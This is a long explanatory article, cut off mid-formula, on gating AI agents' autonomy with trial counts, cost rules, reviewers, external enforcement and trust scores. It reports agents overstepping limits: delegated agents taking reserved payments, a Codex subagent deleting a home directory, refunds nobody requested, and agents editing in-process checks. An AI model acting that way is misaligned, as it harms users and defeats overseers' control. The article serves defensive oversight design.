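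A success rate means little without the number of trials. If an agent succeeds in 95 of 100 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. This range comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact method for success counts that *AgentAssay* (2026) uses to prove guarantees about its pass-or-fail tests of agents. The simulation gate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) approves an agent with a pass rate of at least 95%, sends one between 80% and 95% to a person and rejects the rest. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would have a 39% chance of being approved after 20 simulated cases, but only a 6% chance after 100.

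Requiring a minimum time at each level does not solve this problem. The Agentic Trust Framework requires four weeks at the Junior level. In that time, an agent that handles three damaged-goods refunds a week completes 12 trials, and even a perfect record leaves an upper bound of 22% on its failure rate. An agent that handles 200 a week completes 800, and the same record lowers the bound to 0.4%. A minimum time is still useful as an additional condition, because an agent sees more varied work in four weeks than in one busy afternoon.

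### When the arithmetic misleads

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose all 59 refunds concern kettles from one damaged pallet, with nearly identical photographs. If the agent gets one right, it will probably get them all right, so the shop learns little more than it would from a single trial. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes the same problem when trials share equipment or operators. Taneja and Weber therefore treat the calculated number of trials as a minimum.

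It also assumes that the trials come from the real mix of work. Even then, if one claim in 100 is fraudulent, 59 randomly chosen claims have a 55% chance of containing no fraud, so the shop could qualify an agent that pays every fraudster. The shop would learn faster by deliberately testing fraudulent claims in the sandbox and counting them separately than by adding ordinary trials, but those tests show only how the agent handles the tricks its testers thought of.

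Even a sound bound on the failure rate covers only one action at a time. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent that acts alone 1,000 times will make five mistakes on average and has a 99.3% chance of making at least one. Taneja and Weber suggest starting from the number of failures a firm can tolerate in a quarter and working back to the number of trials. Rating many configurations separately adds the risk that some will pass by luck. If 100 configurations all have a failure rate exactly at the limit, about five will pass a test at 95% confidence.

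Taneja and Weber propose that operators choose the tolerable failure rate by type of action: 10% for editing documents, 5% for ordinary system commands and 2% for changes to business logic. Showing that an agent meets the 10% limit takes 29 clean trials, and the 2% limit takes 149. Their product currently applies one threshold to all three types. For 13 of its 33 action classes, including destructive commands and access to credentials, no number of clean trials is enough, because mistakes in those classes cannot be undone.

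### Average success and repeated success

Two agents with the same average success rate can need very different supervision. Suppose four in five of a shop's claims are for damaged goods and the rest are for changes of mind. One agent gets every damaged-goods claim right and every change-of-mind claim wrong, while another has an 80% chance of getting any claim right. Both average 80%. The shop can give the first agent a high level of autonomy for damaged-goods claims and none for change-of-mind claims, but it can't separate the second agent's good work from its bad work by type of claim.

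*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds on a fraction q of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2q − 1)². This is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. In the example, the first agent's consistency is 1 and the second's is 0.36. The measure is useful only alongside the success rate, because an agent that always fails also scores 1.

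Consistency also matters to customers, because a shop treats people arbitrarily if the same claim succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday. The chance that the second agent handles one claim correctly on four separate attempts is only 41%. Rabanser and colleagues also rerun tasks with different wording, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and with simulated tool faults. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that accuracy rose over 24 months of releases but reliability improved only slightly. They keep safety out of the combined score because an average could hide catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

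*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organisations to set acceptance criteria for the distribution of outcomes over repeated runs instead of the result of a single run. But repeated runs of one case do not replace new cases. Ten attempts at each of 30 claims show how consistent the agent is on those claims, but the test still covers only 30 claims.

### READY: qualifying the agent with its reviewers

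Firms rarely need an agent to work entirely alone, so the company Scale AI qualifies the agent and its human reviewers as one system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set out the method, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, in September 2026. The firm first states what counts as success in its workflow and how reliable the whole system must be. The evaluation then has three steps:

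1. Run the agent on representative cases and keep a full record of each run.
2. On half of the cases, find the cheapest rule for sending work to a person that still meets the reliability target.
3. Freeze that rule and apply it to the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range reaches the target.

When people review the agent's work only after it has finished, the reliability of the whole system is

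c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the agent handles alone, a is its success rate on those cases and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest. The cost is the price of running the agent on every case plus the price of a review multiplied by the share reviewed. With fixed prices, the cheapest rule for a given agent is the one that sends the fewest cases to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 750 audits of hospital records with 16 systems. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent searched the record, applied the clinical standard, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Cases below a confidence threshold went to review. The researchers measured how well the stated confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across the systems, where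 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The target was 76% reliability. Six of the systems illustrate the range of results:

| System | Accuracy alone | Cases sent to review | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
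| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 would have needed the least supervision, but it failed because the lower bound on its reliability was below the target, even though the estimate itself was just above it. The researchers also chose each rule to beat the target by five percentage points on the first half of the cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the rules chosen this way qualified on the second half. Without the margin, 46% did, because a rule that only just meets the target on the data used to choose it will often fail on new data.

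The study's weakest point is that it had no human reviewers. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, and every result depends on that figure. If reviewers get 80% right instead, the average share of cases sent to review, across all systems and targets, rises from 53% to 76%. One strength of the method is that it calculates how accurate reviewers must be for each system to qualify, which a firm can check against its own staff. Sonnet 5 needs reviewers who are right in at least 68% of cases, and GPT-5.6-Luna needs 89%.

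The target is also low, since it allows nearly one wrong audit in four. At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person, so the agents saved reviewers little work. When success also required the agent to follow the proper process, the average share of cases sent for review rose from 53% to 70%.

The trial counted all failures equally, although the method allows a firm to add a limit on severe losses. It also tested only review of completed work. A refund agent needs review mid-task, before the money is sent, and the reviewer's answer changes what the agent does next. In such cases the method requires new runs that include the reviewer, a test that Chatrath and colleagues leave to future work.

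### The ProofAgent Index

Bousetouane's ProofAgent Index combines test results with evidence about the organisation. His company, ProofAgent.ai, develops both the index and the software that calculates it. The index has four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 100:

- Evaluation: how the agent behaved in tests, including its safety, tool use and resistance to manipulation
- Context: the quality of its instructions, reference material, tool descriptions and guardrails
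- Compliance: evidence that it meets the applicable laws and controls
- Governance: whether the organisation has an owner, approvals, monitoring and a way to reverse the agent's actions

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four dimension scores, which is the fourth root of their product when the weights are equal. A weak dimension lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, but often not by much. One finance agent scored 48, 78, 82 and 78, which gave it an index of 70, compared with an ordinary average of 71.5. Its high scores for paperwork offset most of the effect of its low score for behaviour.

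Hard blocks are meant to catch problems that the mean score can hide. A prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of tool limits or missing mandatory evidence caps the score at 64, just below the review threshold of 65, and puts the agent in the "Blocked" band. Without a block, a score below 65 means "Not ready", 65 to 84 means "Ready with caveats" and 85 or more means "Ready". The index also withholds approval when evidence for a whole dimension is missing, which is safer than guessing a score.

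To validate the index, Bousetouane tested 12 configurations, combining the same two industries, three models and two set-ups as in the 10,000-turn test. Bousetouane scored each configuration on 25 turns, then tested it on 10 separate turns with different traps.

| Band | Configurations | Passed the exam | Failed the exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ready with caveats | 3 | 1 | 2 |
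| Ready | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The paper reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98. Here, that is the chance that a randomly chosen failing configuration scores lower than a randomly chosen passing one. With eight failures and four passes, there are 32 such pairs. The index ordered 31 correctly and tied on one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 31.5/32.

The figure is less impressive than it looks. Two of the three configurations rated "Ready with caveats" failed, including the finance agent, which scored 70, so a firm that released agents with that rating would have released mostly bad ones. The six blocked configurations already scored below 57, so the cap never changed a result.

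The paper's main claim is that behaviour in tests is not enough to judge readiness, and it reports an AUC of only 0.80 for the Evaluation score alone. But in its own results table, all four passing configurations have Evaluation scores of 96 or more and all eight failing ones have scores below 53, which gives an AUC of 1, not 0.80. In this sample, adding the other three dimensions made the prediction slightly worse.

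The same software also set the traps and judged the answers in both the exam and the tests behind the score. The exam therefore shows that the index predicts performance on more traps of the same type, but not that it predicts failures in a hospital or bank. The exam had only ten turns, so an agent that made no mistakes could still fail on a quarter of such traps.

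## How the gate chooses between allowing, reviewing and refusing

The gate's choice depends on the upper bound on the agent's failure rate and on how much harm an error would do. A shop could accept a 5% failure rate on $40 refunds but not on account deletions. The choice also depends on how many errors a reviewer would catch, what the review costs and what the shop loses if the action never happens.

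### Putting a price on each outcome

One way to combine these quantities is to work out the expected cost of each outcome and choose the cheapest. The rule that follows is an illustration, not a published standard. It uses five quantities:

- p: the upper bound on the failure rate, calculated from the clean trials
- L: the loss from an error
- d: the share of errors that a reviewer catches
- c: the cost of a review
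- V: the value of the action, which the shop gives up if the gate refuses it

Allowing the action costs p × L on average. Reviewing it costs c + p × L × (1 − d), since the shop pays the reviewer and still bears the errors that get past the review. Refusing costs V. This gives two tests, and the second matters only where the first has already ruled out allowing the action:

review instead of allowing when p × L × d > c

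refuse when p × L × (1 − d) + c > V

Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 80% of errors, a review costs $3 and each request is worth $10 to the shop. A wrong refund costs $40. Wrongly deleting an account costs $5,000 in compensation, staff time and lost business.

| Action | Clean trials | Cost of allowing | Cost of reviewing | Cost of refusing | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 10 | $10.36 | $5.07 | $10 | Review |
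| Refund | 59 | $1.98 | $3.40 | $10 | Allow |
| Deletion | 59 | $247.54 | $52.51 | $10 | Refuse |
| Deletion | 1,000 | $14.96 | $5.99 | $10 | Review |
| Deletion | 5,000 | $2.99 | $3.60 | $10 | Allow |

The rule refuses refunds until the agent has two clean trials, because the bound is 95% or more before then. It requires review until 31 clean trials and then allows refunds. For deletions, it refuses until 427 clean trials, requires review until 3,993 and then allows. With one error in the record, the rule allows refunds after 49 trials instead of 31. The shop can do this calculation once, when it sets a readiness level, and the gate then looks up the result for each tool call.

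The rule is sensitive to d, the share of errors that reviewers catch, which a firm has to measure on its own staff. If the shop's reviewers catch only half of the errors, the rule refuses deletions for longer, until 1,069 clean trials, but allows them without review sooner, from 2,495. Refunds go unreviewed after 19 clean trials instead of 31. Review ends sooner because reviews that catch fewer errors are less likely to be worth their $3 cost. A shop that wants to keep reviewing for longer can improve its reviews.

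### Tests of cost-based gates

Choosing the option with the lowest expected penalty, with "ask someone" as one of the options, is a much older idea than language models. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies it to robots that receive instructions in ordinary language. The operator fills in a table of penalties: 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking an unnecessary question and 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should act when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, refuse when it is below 2/5 and ask in between. The thresholds adjust automatically when the operator changes a penalty.

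Derner tested the gate on written decisions by three small models, with no physical robot. The gate allowed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. In new settings, its cost was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons. The gate gets its probabilities by asking the model about each instruction several times and calibrating the answers, so they describe the instruction and not the agent's record at the task.

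*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) comes closer to gating on readiness, because its rule uses the agent's own measured accuracy at diagnosing what went wrong. The accuracy that matters is that of the classifier the agent is using, even if a better one exists. In the paper's worked example, a robot that is right 40% of the time should ask a person first, because its expected cost is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts on its own diagnosis. At 80% accuracy it should act, because the expected cost falls to 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

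The closest published equivalent for tool calls is a controller that *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation. It multiplies the estimated probability of failure by the consequence, discounts the result by how much risk each type of check removes, and adds a penalty for the check. The checks include automatic verification, a sandbox run and human approval. Each method had the same computing budget over 20 runs of 120,000 actions each. When the gate considered only the probability of failure, 14.75% of tasks included a seriously harmful error. The full rule reduced this to 7.02%. A simpler gate that ranked actions by probability times consequence did slightly better, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to people, compared with 8.7% under the full rule. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering consequences, and the other terms in the full rule mainly saved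 reviewers' time. The simulation assumes that human approval removes 96% of the risk, a figure the researchers did not measure.

### When a price is not enough

Refusing an action also makes it harder to gather the evidence that could end the refusal. While the gate refuses deletions, staff cannot supervise the agent on real ones, so the first 427 trials must come from a sandbox or shadow mode. If the shop receives 20 deletion requests a month, shadow mode takes more than 21 months. Reaching 3,993 trials through reviewed work would then take almost 15 more years. A sandbox is much faster but uses invented customers.

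A shop can reduce the number of trials the agent needs by making the action less damaging. If it first suspends an account and erases it only after 30 days, staff can undo most mistakes, and the loss from a mistake might fall to $100. The same rule then allows deletions with review after 7 clean trials and without review after 79.

Some actions have no such safety net, and there a fixed ban may be better than a price. The $5,000 is the shop's estimate of its own loss and leaves out the loss to the customer whose history disappears. The 3,993 ordinary trials also don't cover a fraudster who tries to get someone else's account deleted with a request unlike any of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates an action to a person if the agent's probability of success is too low, if the action is irreversible or if it exceeds a spending limit, so irreversible actions always go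 to a person, whatever the agent's record. Taneja and Weber's product treats destructive commands the same way. Zhang and colleagues instead use reversibility to decide which checks are available, with a sandbox for reversible changes and human approval for serious irreversible ones. When they removed those options and left only automatic verification, the share of harmful tasks rose from 7.02% to 15.53%.

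A ban on unreviewed action has its own cost, because a person has to approve every deletion indefinitely.

### Gates based on verification and on roles

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, starts from that problem. If a person has to approve every irreversible call, the argument goes, approval becomes a rubber stamp at any real scale. Metere's gate therefore sets the amount of human review according to how well someone has verified the skill that the agent is following. There are four levels:

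- Unverified: every irreversible call goes to a person.
- Declared: a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within a declared list. The gate approves irreversible calls on the list automatically and sends others to its normal approval process, which may involve a person.
- Tested: the skill has also passed trials in which several agents tried to cause destructive actions. The gate checks its log against the actual changes throughout the session and stops the session if they differ.
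- Formal: a machine-checked proof shows that the skill stays within its list. Metere calls this level aspirational.

Nobody can raise a level during a session, and the levels are discrete because an agent might use arguments to raise a continuous score. The tested level requires the log to match the actual changes exactly, so every change must have an approved entry and every entry marked as executed must correspond to a change. In 27,000 simulated runs, this check raised no false alarms and caught every fault that Metere planted.

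The check covers which action the agent took and what it acted on, but not whether the content was right. A refund of the wrong amount to the right customer would pass. Metere's levels therefore show that a skill stays within its powers, but the shop would still need its own count of correct refunds before it stopped reviewing refunds.

In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) describe Skilder, a product their company sells. It groups tools into roles such as "Tier 1 Support" and "Billing Admin". An agent starts with a list of roles, loads the one it needs and can then call only the tools in the roles it has loaded. The operator fixes at the start which roles a session may load.

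Loading a role does not show that an agent is competent, because the agent can load it with a single request, without passing a test or showing a record of past work. An agent that has never issued a correct refund can still load the support role. The list of permitted roles and the caps attached to each limit what the agent can do. To use Skilder as a readiness gate, a shop would have to offer each configuration only the roles for which it had qualified.

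The company's simulated tests show that a hard limit can reduce the damage from an agent's poor judgement without correcting it. In one test, a user demanded an immediate refund of $1,200 when the limit was $500, and six models made ten attempts each. With the whole list of tools and no limit in the software, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. With Skilder, no refund exceeded $500, but in nine trials the agent paid out $500 that the user had not requested.

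In another test, company policy allowed a refund only after the agent had offered two alternatives. Agents with the full list of tools issued the refund too early in 9 of 30 trials. A software rule that enforced the order cut this to zero, both in Skilder and in an ordinary set-up, so the benefit came from the external rule and not from the roles. Skilder's extra steps also lowered success on four ordinary support tasks, from 229 of 240 trials without it to 198 of 240 with it, mostly because two of the models struggled to load roles properly.

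### Enforcement outside the agent

A gate's decision is binding only if the agent has no other way to use the tool. An agent that can run commands may be able to edit a check that runs in its own program. If it holds the password to the payment system, it can pay a refund without calling the gate. The check should therefore run in a separate process that holds the credentials, and the payment system should accept calls only from that process.

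In Microsoft's (2026) published design for a loan assistant, the policy checks, the list of permitted tools and the audit log run in the same process as the agent. Microsoft describes the toolkit as application-level middleware and says that it does not isolate the agent at the operating system or hardware level. This setup is enough to stop ordinary mistakes, but it is weaker against an agent that someone has manipulated into running its own code.

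*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design that Amazon Web Services (AWS) published without results, places checks both inside and outside the agent's process. Fast filters inside the process look for warning signs such as known attack phrases and passwords in the tool's inputs. A gateway outside it then checks every tool call against written rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway check works the same way however the developer built the agent. The agent's tier, which AWS derives from a running score, determines which rules apply. One rule forbids agents on probation from using tools that write, execute or delete until they are promoted.

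The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits. It also blocks a call that one rule permits and another forbids, so adding a permission cannot accidentally cancel a ban. An operator can stop every agent at once by adding a single rule that forbids all calls, which usually takes effect within seconds.

Small errors in such rules can change the gate's decisions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language customers write them in, gives an example rule meant to let only one employee use a refund tool, for refunds of "$500 or less". As written, the rule permits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A shop could catch such errors before they affect customers by using AWS's log-only mode, which records what the rules would have decided without blocking anything.

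The gateway also hides forbidden tools from the agent, since a model is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen. Hiding tools also reduces the amount of text the model processes. With 225 tools, Stettler and colleagues measured 51,330 tokens (units of text) for one customer lookup with every tool listed and 9,084 with Skilder. The gateway still checks each call, because an agent might guess a hidden tool's name. The shop should hide only the tools that the gate would refuse outright, because the agent cannot propose an action to a reviewer if the tool that needs approval is hidden.

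The gate should use fixed rules to decide how to handle an action, and a language model may at most advise on the action's risk. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that a model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent can be deceived by it too and label a dangerous request as safe.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions in the software that surrounds a model, Joshi (2026) requires that checks for prohibitions come first and that no later step can turn a refusal into permission. Joshi's own software does not yet fully meet this requirement.

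A reviewer's rejection also has to take effect at the point where the tool runs. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined a widely used design that records a rejection only as a message and relies on a later routing step to block the call. This worked on the normal route, but in one framework, Deep Agents, the researchers reproduced a case in which a call ran after the rejection had arrived.

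### Chains of delegating agents

Many systems split work among several agents, and a gate that checks only the last one can miss where the request came from. Suppose the shop has a drafting agent that may not spend money and a refund agent that may. If the drafting agent can ask the refund agent to pay, it can in effect spend money. AWS prevents this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) states a similar principle for permissions, which it treats as well established: an agent at the end of a chain may do only what every step permits.

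In *MasDrift* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured what happens without such a rule. They gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions, such as issuing a payment, for later approval. Nobody tried to attack or mislead the agents. Agents working alone took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. When a supervising agent passed work to others, the share was 2.7% with one level of supervisors and 19.8% with three. More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handover, when the supervisor restated the task in its own words. A similar failure became public in July 2026, when a user asked OpenAI's Codex agent to clean up one project folder and a subordinate agent deleted most of the user's home directory.

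The researchers then compared two gates. The first checked each call against the user's original request, which it kept outside the chain. It reduced unauthorised actions with every combination of models and blocked at most 3.5% of necessary calls. The second let each agent pass on a permission list that it could narrow but never widen. It eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of necessary calls, because agents could not foresee which permissions those further down the chain would need and removed too many.

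That result is evidence against letting agents do the narrowing, but not against the lowest-level rule itself. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure calculates the remaining permissions at each step and counts down a budget of irreversible actions that no agent can renegotiate. The lowest-level rule would still require the shop to qualify its coordinating agent for refunds, although that agent never pays one. A sensible gate would apply the rule separately to each action class and also check each call against what the customer or employee originally asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing at each step as an intuition that a few early sources share, not a settled consensus.

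A rating for one agent also does not carry over to a team. When Xu and colleagues paired a strong lead model with weaker subordinates, unauthorised actions occurred in 12.5% of tasks, compared with 0.6% when the strong model filled every role. A readiness level should therefore cover the whole team as one configuration. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent that is good at a task may not be good at judging other agents, so a system may need separate permissions for delegating.

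### When no reviewer answers

If nobody responds to a held action, the gate can refuse it after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder, according to Joshi. Four of the five systems Joshi compared wait indefinitely. This avoids attributing to the reviewer a decision they didn't make, but a customer's refund can sit unanswered all weekend. By contrast, *Right to History* (2026) treats a time-out as a rejection, and Metere's gate also refuses by default when a reviewer does not reply. AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer first, then falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action.

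When no reviewer is available, holding the request is normally a better default than applying the cost rule. With only allowing and refusing left to compare, the rule would allow a refund after 11 clean trials instead of 31. The gate would therefore be less strict every night after the staff went home, and fraudsters would soon learn to send requests then. The rule also overstates the cost of refusing, because a refund paid on Monday is worth almost as much as one paid on Saturday. If no person is on duty, as in a scheduled overnight job, Joshi recommends that the software immediately refuse anything that would need approval.

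The agent can keep working while it waits for a reviewer. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the exact call and sends it to the reviewer, while the agent handles other work or tells the customer about the delay. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information and can keep looking for it while the person is away. In its example, the agent should search until five searches have failed, then wait. The shop's agent might look for the courier's damage report, which could settle the claim before anyone reads it.

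An approval that arrives late may be out of date. By Monday another employee may have refunded the kettle, or the shop may have lowered the agent's level. In *Faramesh* (2026), an action that a person approves must therefore pass through the gate again under the current rules before it can run. The software must also avoid repeating steps that it finished before the pause. In the study of agent frameworks that found the ignored rejection, a test set-up that grouped a finished edit with a pending one repeated the finished edit after approval, a fault that would pay the customer twice if the action were a refund.

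## How ratings rise and fall while the agent works

A readiness level reflects the trials available when it was set. Every refund the agent then handles, correctly or not, adds evidence, and the level should change to match. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing autonomy levels in advance, but gives no formula. Four published designs provide one, but none includes a test showing that its ratings track how often an agent does its work correctly, so they are useful mainly for the reasoning behind their rules.

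### Why demotion is faster than promotion

Most designs raise an agent's level slowly and lower it quickly, partly because a mistake carries more information than a success. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent gets 1% or 10% of refunds wrong. A correct refund raises the odds that the shop has the better agent by a factor of only 1.1 (99% divided by 90%). A wrong refund cuts those odds by a factor of 10, so it takes about 24 correct refunds to offset one wrong one.

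The shop pays for unnecessary reviews if it demotes its agent too early, and for errors a reviewer would have caught if it demotes too late. With the shop's earlier figures ($3 for a review that catches 80% of errors), a review pays for itself when the failure rate is above 9.4% for $40 refunds and 0.075% for $5,000 deletions.

How quickly an agent is demoted should depend on the action. An agent that has just earned permission to delete without review after 4,000 clean trials should lose it after one mistake, because the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 0.12%. One wrong refund in a record of 100 leaves the upper bound at 4.7%, so the agent can continue. If the shop demoted its agent after any wrong refund, even a good agent would rarely keep its level, because an agent with a 1% failure rate that handles 200 refunds a week has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake that week.

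Software and people can also share the decision to change a rating. Larsen and Moghaddam let a fixed program lower a skill's level after a severe regression, but only a person may raise it. They don't specify how results should otherwise change a level.

In a simulation, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in quick demotion (*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*). They generated 100 histories of an agent's trust, stability and risk, combined the three into a readiness score, and used it to assign one of six levels of authority. Their rule raises the level by one after three consecutive scores clearly above the current level's range, but lowers it at once if the score drops by more than 0.10 in a single interval. They compared this rule with a symmetric one, which requires three consecutive readings to move the level in either direction, and with a fixed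 level.

In each history, the agent's condition worsened for 20 intervals. The table shows in how many of them the agent had more authority than its score supported.

| How the decline arrived | Quick demotion | Symmetric rule | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

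Quick demotion worked very well against a sudden collapse but did about as badly as no updating against a gradual decline. The rule responds to how fast the score falls, so a score that slips by 0.05 at a time never triggers it, however low it gets. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the score itself, but have not tested it. The histories came from a random number generator, not real agents, so the results show how the rules behave but not how often agents decline slowly.

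### A weighted score with four tiers

The graduated autonomy design from AWS scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, using a weighted average of five dimensions. In this example, the shop's agent gets 42 of 50 actions right and has perfect scores on everything else.

| Dimension | What it measures | Weight | Example score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct results | 25% | 84 | 21 |
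| Safety | Staying within limits and permitted tools | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Consistency | Predictable use of tools | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Compliance | Reasoning before acting and respecting guardrails | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Efficiency | No needless retries or waste | 15% | 100 | 15 |
| Total | | 100% | | 96 |

The total determines the agent's tier. Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests.

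| Tier | Permissions | Score to enter from below | Score at which the agent drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | Read and list only | None | None |
| T2, Supervised | Also write; a person approves high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3, Trusted | Execute and modify; people review anomalies | 76 | 71 |
| T4, Autonomous | Full access; people audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

To move up, the agent must hold the entry score for the whole 50-action window. The five-point gap between the two thresholds stops an agent near a boundary from moving back and forth between tiers. With a single threshold of 91, an agent whose score wandered between 89 and 93 would repeatedly gain and lose full access, but with the gap it stays in its current tier. Two agents with the same score of 93 can therefore be in different tiers because one fell to that score and the other rose to it.

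The system demotes an agent immediately if it detects an attempt to inject instructions into the agent's input or if the safety score falls below a separate floor. The floor serves the same purpose as the hard blocks in the ProofAgent Index. Operators can also limit the safety score by rejecting proposed actions. If they reject 30% of them, the safety score cannot exceed 70 and the total cannot exceed 94. A total of 94 or less keeps a T3 agent out of T4 but doesn't by itself remove an agent already in T4. Whether that agent keeps full access depends on the floor, whose value AWS does not publish.

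In the example, accuracy has no floor. An agent that gets eight of 50 actions wrong but has perfect scores otherwise totals 96, exactly enough to enter the top tier. If those other scores stay perfect, its accuracy can then fall to 64% before the total drops to 91. Some mistakes would probably lower the other scores too, but the shop should not rely on that. It could set a second floor for accuracy, much higher for T4 than for T2.

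Even a perfect window is weak evidence for full access. After 50 actions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 5.8%, so an agent that issues 200 refunds a week could get 11 or 12 wrong. If the rule requires 50 successive scores, each covering the latest 50 actions, a perfect record covers 99 actions and the bound is 3.0%. The window also counts every kind of action. If the agent makes four tool calls for each refund request, 50 actions cover about 12 refunds, so the bound for refunds is 22%. At T1 the agent can only read, so its promotion to write access is based only on how well it reads.

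Rolling windows overlap, so they can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten successive rolling windows of 50 actions contain only 59 different actions, while ten separate blocks contain 500. *The Digital Apprentice* therefore uses separate blocks for promotion decisions and rolling windows for monitoring. For each skill, it calculates the share of outputs in a block that a person corrected.

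AWS offers its weights and boundaries as a starting template that customers can change, and it reports no results from using them. Customers who adopt the template should at least lengthen the window for T4.

### An estimated success rate

Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, base promotion on an estimate of how likely an agent is to behave properly. Their system gives each agent, and each piece of information, a numbered trust level. An agent cannot see information more sensitive than its own level allows, so a promotion gives it access to more sensitive information. The calculation has four steps:

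1. Look at the agent's last 100 operations and mark each as a success, if it involved no violation, or as a violation.
2. Add the successes to a count α and the violations to a count β, both of which start at 1.
3. Divide α by α + β to get the estimated success rate.
4. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, for example 0.98, a verifier may raise the agent by one level.

The starting counts express a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before any evidence. The possible rates then follow a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion, and the estimate is its mean. After 48 clean operations, α is 49 and β is 1, so the mean is 49/50, or 0.98. One more success raises the estimate above the threshold.

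But the mean lies in the middle of the plausible range, and the lower end matters more when the shop is deciding whether to trust an agent. After 48 successes, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is below 94%, so an agent could qualify for a 98% threshold while committing a violation in one operation out of 17. To prevent this, the shop could require the lower bound, rather than the mean, to exceed the threshold.

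In the full method, operations involving more sensitive information count for more. Each operation's weight is c × e^(−k × level), where level 0 is the most sensitive and c and k are positive constants. If both constants are 1, a success at level 0 adds 1 to α and a success at level 3 adds only 0.05. With these values, even 100 clean operations at level 3 give an estimate of just 0.86, so an agent cannot earn access to sensitive records by handling trivial ones. The reported test settings do not include c or k, although these constants determine how many operations a promotion takes. For a larger promotion, Li and colleagues look further back, to 150 or 200 operations.

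A single violation immediately demotes the agent to one step below the level of the information it mishandled. However, the promotion formula can allow the verifier to promote the agent again straight afterwards. Suppose an agent has 99 clean operations and then commits a violation. If every operation has the same weight, its last 100 operations give an estimate of 100/102, or 0.9804, which is above the threshold. An operator who uses this rule should therefore clear the record at each demotion and require the agent to earn its level from new work.

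The verifier is a language model that reviews the agent's logs before it changes a level. In tests on 332 deceptive screens, the full system cut the share of unsafe actions from 56–79%, depending on the model, to zero. The tests combined the trust levels with several other protections and did not isolate the promotion rule, so they do not show whether its 0.98 threshold is sensible.

### A score that falls fast and recovers slowly

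The design by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, issues a short-lived permit for each tool call it approves, and one condition for a permit is a trust score t between 0 and 1. Two formulas update the score:

after a normal outcome, t becomes t + r(1 − t)

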